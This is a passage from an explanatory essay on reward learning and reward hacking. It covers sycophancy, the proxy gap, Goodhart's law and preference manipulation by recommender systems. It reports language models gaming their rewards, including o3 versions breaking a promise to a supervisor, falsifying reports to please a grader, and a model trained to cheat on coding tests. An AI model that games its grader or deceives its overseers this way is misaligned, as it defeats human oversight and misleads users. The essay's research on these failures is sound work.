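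Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that correlates with agreeing with the user, and measured how strongly each dataset activated it. Preference data was not consistently more sycophantic than imitation data, and the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many imitation examples as preference examples. They conclude that developers' choice of imitation data deserves more of the blame for sycophancy, and raters' preferences less.

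The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Yang and colleagues found that the preferred answers in the comparison data were on average more sycophantic than the rejected ones in all three models, the bias Shapira and colleagues describe. If reward models favor agreement on only a minority of prompts, preference training should raise sycophancy on some prompts and lower it on others, with a small overall effect.

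They differ on how often preference training causes an increase. Shapira and colleagues treat it as common and report one in a model trained with PPO. But on the test closest to theirs, which measures abandoning a correct answer, preference training lowered the score in two of the three open models. The difference could come from the models, the comparisons or the training method.

Neither result fully rules out the influence of raters. Much of the imitation data came from larger models that had gone through preference training, so raters' tastes may have entered the data that way. Yang and colleagues could not trace this because the larger models' training data isn't public.

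More worrying for companies that train on user reactions is Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that sycophancy would increase when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, since people tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs. A contractor who doesn't share the user's mistake has less reason to reward it, but a thumbs-up always comes from the person who wrote the prompt. Neither paper tested this, though an experiment would be easy to design. Users and independent raters could judge the same answers, and researchers could compare the rewards learned from each group.

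### When the model works out what earns reward

Meta's chatbot said "bye" too often because the word had earned hearts, and it could learn this habit without representing hearts at all. A model could also learn to work out what its training rewards and then do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account by the same team at Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a case in which a user asked a model for a random odd number. A stray note in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

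Such behavior is usually invisible, because the grader normally rewards what the developers want. The team therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In these, OpenAI's automatic code grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure is:

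grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader likes them − rate when the grader dislikes them

The documents have to change the model's beliefs about the grader and about users together, because if they covered only the grader, a helpful model might infer that users liked comprehensions too. When the grader's and users' preferences conflict, a positive gap means that the model follows the grader's.

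Højmark and colleagues applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. Gaps between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

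They then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. In one set of documents the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and in the other they wanted the opposite:

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
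|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it was trained on any of the documents. It did so much less often when the documents led it to believe that the grader valued honesty, but it mostly went on breaking its promise when they said that the company's leadership did. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

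The method also passed a check on models from outside the team. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on coding tests. The cheating version's average grader gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For a second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, the gap rose much less, from 2 points to 15.

The evidence for a trend comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks. The rise was also small or uncertain on some of the coding tests, and the researchers had to adjust their documents extensively before the method worked reliably. If the documents made the grader more persuasive than the other parties, that could inflate every gap but wouldn't explain why the gap grew between versions given the same documents.

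The reward in this experiment came from an automatic grader, so the result doesn't directly concern raters, user reactions or population metrics. Højmark and colleagues chose coding partly because the tasks contain clear cues about what earns reward, such as tests that must pass. A model trained on click-through rates gets fewer such cues. But if it learned to seek clicks anyway, it might write honest ads when it believed a review rewarded honesty and exaggerate on the live site.

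## What would justify trusting a learned reward

A learned reward is trustworthy if increasing it also produces more of what its designers want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between the true objective and the reward the *proxy gap*. Splitting this gap into three parts shows what more data can fix.

Suppose a shop's reward model predicts an average click-through rate of 3.5% for a trained policy's texts. The actual rate is 3.3%, and those clicks lead to only as many purchases as a 3.0% rate would have with the old texts. The reward therefore overstates the benefit by 0.5 percentage points. On the old texts, the reward model overestimated click rates by only 0.05 points.

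| Gap | What it separates | Size here | What narrows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement gap | The goal and the metric | 0.30 | A better metric |
| Learning gap | The metric and the reward model's scores on old texts | 0.05 | More comparisons of the same kind |
| Shift gap | The reward model's error on old texts and its error on the policy's texts | 0.15 | Data on the policy's texts |

More click data can't close the measurement gap. AdLlama's live test addressed the learning and shift gaps together by showing that real clicks rose, but it didn't address the measurement gap because it didn't report purchases. When raters supply the data, the metric is the judgment that a very large panel would give under the same guidelines, so the measurement gap includes whatever the guidelines omit and whatever the panel can't see.

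### What comparisons leave undetermined

Even unlimited comparisons don't fully determine a reward. Bradley-Terry probabilities depend only on the difference between two scores, which stays the same if every answer to a prompt x gains the same amount f(x):

[r(A) + f(x)] − [r(B) + f(x)] = r(A) − r(B)

The best policy under RLHF's objective stays the same too, because the extra term multiplies the probability of every answer to the prompt by the same factor, exp(f(x)/β), which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

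*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test: ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. Choosing between answers to one prompt passes this test. Showing a suggestion only when its score is above 2 fails, because a different f(x), the constant added to all of a prompt's scores, could change the decision. To support such a rule, the data would need comparisons with a fixed option, such as showing nothing. Click-through rates have a natural zero, but a reward model trained only on which text won does not. A team can check a system by adding a different constant to each prompt's scores and seeing whether any decision changes.

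Comparisons can also fail to show how much better one answer is. A Bradley-Terry model estimates the size of the gap from how often people choose the worse answer. Skalse and colleagues show that if people always choose the better answer, comparisons reveal only the order, which isn't enough when an action has uncertain results. Suppose headline A beats B and B beats C, and a company can use B or try a style that produces A half the time and C half the time. If A is worth 10 and C is worth 0, the style averages 5, so B is the better choice if it is worth 9 but not if it is worth 1.

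With very heavy traffic, the text with the higher click rate wins almost every test, so labels that record only the winner approach this noiseless case. Recording the click counts as well avoids the problem. Raters' disagreements are informative only if they become rarer as the difference in quality grows. A team can check this by having several raters judge pairs whose difference in quality is known.

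Different rewards can also fit the same average outcome but make different predictions when conditions change. Suppose customers who are promised next-day delivery have an average satisfaction of 0.5, and half of their parcels arrive late. Satisfaction could be 1 for parcels on time and 0 for late ones, or 0.5 for both. In a new market where 90% of parcels are late, the first possibility predicts an average of 0.1 and the second still predicts 0.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the data reveal only the average value of each action, the learned reward can be almost arbitrary wherever the consequences of actions have changed. A population metric is such an average. The shop could resolve the ambiguity by recording whether each parcel was late.

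### Low error on old outputs

A reward model can fit its training data almost perfectly and still train a bad policy. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the damage for rewards between 0 and 1:

average error on the policy's outputs ≤ C × root-mean-square error on old outputs

C = √(average over old outputs of [P(new) / P(old)]²)

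P(new) is the probability of a prompt and answer under the new policy, and P(old) is the probability of the same pair in the old data. C is 1 if nothing has changed. The bound holds only if anything the new policy writes had some chance of appearing in the old data.

Suppose a reward model scores every answer correctly except one, which it scores 1 when its true value is 0. That answer makes up 1 in 10,000 of the old outputs, so the root-mean-square error on them is only 0.01. If the policy learns to write that answer every time, C is 100 and the bound is 1, which equals the actual error. If the policy writes it 1% of the time, C is 1.4 and the bound is 0.014. The reward model is the same in both cases, so a company can't tell which case it is in from the model's accuracy on old outputs.

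More old data would eventually correct that answer if the reward model were flexible enough. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows why even unlimited old data may not help a less flexible model. A reward model that can't represent people's preferences exactly learns the best approximation for the outputs it was trained on, and a different approximation may be best for the policy's outputs.

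If a text's true quality is 2L − L², where L is its length in hundreds of words, quality peaks at 100 words. Suppose the old texts run from 20 to 80 words and the reward model can only fit a straight line. It then learns that every extra 100 words adds about one point, and more texts of the same lengths only make that estimate more precise. A policy trained on this reward model will keep writing longer texts, although a 200-word text has a true quality of 0. Comparisons between texts of 120 to 180 words would reverse the slope.

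Fresh comparisons are therefore the most direct remedy, but they are expensive. Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old ones and multiply each pair's loss by a weight:

weight = [π(A) · π(B)] / [π₀(A) · π₀(B)]

If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting model to write each of the two answers, the pair gets nine times the weight in training. This weighting outperformed standard PPO and DPO on summarization and chatbot tasks. But if all the texts are under 80 words, reweighting them provides no evidence about texts of 150 words.

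A team can measure how much evidence is left after weighting with the *effective sample size*, (Σw)² / Σw². If 99 pairs have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the 100 pairs carry about as much information as four. Having one pair dominate is worse for clicks than for raters' judgments, because that pair may have the wrong winner. The decisive check for both is to collect new labels on a random sample of the policy's outputs and compare the reward model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on the old labels.

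### What the metric leaves out

Perfect prediction of the metric would still leave the measurement gap. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study what happens when a reward covers only some of the things people value and all of them compete for limited resources. In their example, a recommendation system affects ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality. With some invented starting values, training might proceed like this:

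| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The reward is a good guide at first, because the system has plenty of diversity and little revenue. After the halfway point, each gain in revenue is worth less than the diversity lost. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimization converges, it pushes everything the reward omits to its lowest possible level. The loss can be arbitrarily large if each good thing has diminishing returns relative to the resources it uses, and if something omitted can fall far enough.

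Predicted clicks and accuracy competed in Baidu's headline experiment, though goals like these may not always compete. A clearer headline could be both more accurate and more attractive.

Raters can respond to omitted qualities that are visible in the output, while a click-through rate reflects only those that affect clicking. In both cases, a team can measure several omitted qualities at successive checkpoints. If these qualities start to fall as the reward rises, training has begun to trade them for reward.

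Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyze two remedies. The first is for the system to hold the omitted qualities constant, so that any gain in a suitable reward is a real gain, but this requires knowing which qualities to protect. The second is for the designers to keep changing the reward to cover whatever is currently worth most relative to the resources it uses. In the table, that means rewarding revenue and engagement quality until halfway and then stopping. Changing the reward works only if the system changes slowly enough for the designers to keep up and doesn't waste the resources it takes from the omitted qualities.

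### How far to trust a correlation

Designers usually choose a proxy because it correlates with the goal in ordinary behavior. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore defines a proxy as a reward whose correlation r with the true reward is positive on the outputs of some *base policy*, such as the starting model. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

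In a traffic simulation, for example, higher average speeds were correlated with shorter commutes as long as the cars behaved like human drivers. Self-driving cars trained to raise the average speed learned to block highway on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the true gain, with each gain measured in standard deviations under the base policy:

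true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

Here χ² is the average of π(y | x)/π₀(y | x) − 1 over the new policy's outputs. Like the KL divergence, it measures how far the policy has moved, but it grows much faster when the policy favors outputs that used to be rare.

Best-of-n sampling makes the limit easy to calculate. If r is 0.8 and the proxy scores follow a bell curve:

| Answers to choose from | Proxy gain | √χ² | Guaranteed true gain |
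|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.06 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.04 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.02 | None |

So a correlation of 0.8 justifies choosing the best of four answers, as Chai's chatbot did, but not the best of 100. This limit is for the worst case. If the proxy and the goal followed a joint normal distribution, choosing the best of 100 answers would raise the goal by about 2 standard deviations. Reinforcement learning often moves a model much further from its starting point than choosing from 100 answers does. At a KL divergence of 9, √χ² is at least 90, and the proxy would have to rise by more than 54 standard deviations for the guarantee to apply.

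A penalty on χ² also did well in experiments. In the traffic simulation, the base policy's true reward was −2.28. Training without a penalty lowered it to −57.38, while training with the best χ² penalty raised it to −1.15. In a language-model experiment, the true reward was 16.37 for the starting model, 9.16 after training without a penalty, 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a χ² penalty. The last two are too close to show that χ² is clearly better for language models. That experiment also used a larger reward model's scores as the true reward, so it doesn't test the measurement gap.

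The choice of penalty matters more in long interactions. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each step led to very different blood sugar levels. Penalizing changes in each action therefore didn't guard against this, and Laidlaw and colleagues got much better results by penalizing changes in the situations the policy reached. Similarly, a chatbot that is only slightly more flattering in each answer could, over a long conversation, reach situations the starting model would never have reached.

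To estimate r, a team needs some outputs scored on both the proxy and a closer measure of the goal. If the proxy is rater scores, the closer measure could be a thorough expert check of a few hundred answers. If it is clicks, the closer measure could be purchases in unusually large tests. The team should calculate the correlation among outputs for the same prompt, because a policy can change an ad's wording but not what it advertises.

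### Rare outputs with enormous scores

The usual KL penalty can fail completely if a reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the learned reward as true quality plus error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

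Suppose the chance that an error exceeds t is 1/t². A policy can raise that chance to 1/t and leave its other outputs almost unchanged:

| t | Outputs with errors above t, before | After | Gain in learned reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | about 2 | 0.036 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | about 2 | 0.006 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | about 2 | 0.0008 |

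As t increases, the gain stays the same while the penalty approaches zero, and true quality hardly changes because nearly all the outputs are the same as before. Making the extreme outputs another ten times as common would bring a gain of about 20, and the penalty would still approach zero. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a KL divergence of 0.0008 allows a gain of at most 0.04.

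Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. This result requires independence. Suppose quality follows a standard bell curve, and a reward model judges very good and very bad outputs perfectly but makes large errors in both directions on mediocre ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, yet if they are large enough, the highest-scoring outputs are all mediocre.

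Optimizing a learned reward is riskier if its largest errors fall on the worst outputs. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs such a case. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. A reward model trained on clicks could produce the strong form if it overrates false promises more than anything else.

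The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. The researchers scored 30,000 random sequences of tokens and 16,000 texts written by a chatbot, then searched for inputs with unusually high scores. Using the best input they found 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 and added about 13 units of KL divergence, because the input was so improbable. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it doesn't rule out worse cases.

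These were reward models of the kind trained on preferences between answers. Among business metrics, a click-through rate can't exceed 1, but revenue per customer can be heavy-tailed because a few customers spend a great deal. Capping the reward prevents enormous scores, but it also removes the incentive to seek real gains or avoid real losses beyond the cap. A cap doesn't prevent ordinary reward hacking either, since the scorer that gave "message message pity introduction" 0.99996 had a maximum of 1.

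A team can look for heavy tails by averaging how far scores above a threshold exceed it. As the threshold rises, that average shrinks for a bell curve and grows for a tail like 1/t². The team also needs to check the real quality of the highest-scored outputs, because a histogram of scores can't show whether the reward's errors are independent of quality.

### When the policy changes the people

All these results treat the goal as fixed, but a policy can change what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want a recommendation system to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows them anyway, Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants to see more of them.

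Suppose Bob values each conspiracy video at −100 before the change and +100 after it, and other videos at 0. The value of ten conspiracy videos depends on whose preferences count:

| Preferences used | Value of ten conspiracy videos |
|---|---|
| Bob's at the time of each video | −100 + 9 × 100 = +800 |
| Bob's before the change | −1,000 |
| Bob's after the change | +1,000 |

Training on the total number of clicks uses the first row, since each click reflects what the person wants at that moment. From the third video on, changing what Bob wants produces more clicks. Collecting more click data won't reveal the problem, because Bob sincerely wants the later videos he clicks on.

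Using only the earlier preferences also has a drawback. A therapy chatbot that keeps optimizing for the wishes a client had at the start may encourage habits the client would have come to question. Judging by the later preferences gives the system the most freedom to manipulate. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to this case, because raters judge an answer after reading it and the answer can persuade them. Raters' judgments are still safer in one respect, because raters don't usually spend months with the system as users do.

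A reward that counts only the next click removes some of these incentives, because Bob loses 100 points on the first conspiracy video and the later gains no longer count. But a short horizon isn't safe in general either, because it favors clickbait, which gets a click now and damages trust later. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful. The most cautious objective accepts a policy only if every version of the person would prefer it to a system that did nothing. In Bob's case, the only policy that qualifies is doing nothing. The same numbers could describe a music student who hates practicing at first and is later glad to have learned, and most people would approve of that influence. The two cases are mathematically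 identical, so a company has to make a moral judgment about which changes are acceptable.

A company can at least measure how its recommendation system changes users' preferences. Carroll and colleagues define influence as a departure from how a person's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing. The company could estimate this by randomly withholding the system from some users for several months. It would ask both groups at the start and end what they want to see and how they would like their tastes to change. If the users with the system came to want more conspiracy videos than the others, and few had wanted that change at the start, the extra clicks would be poor evidence that the system had served them.
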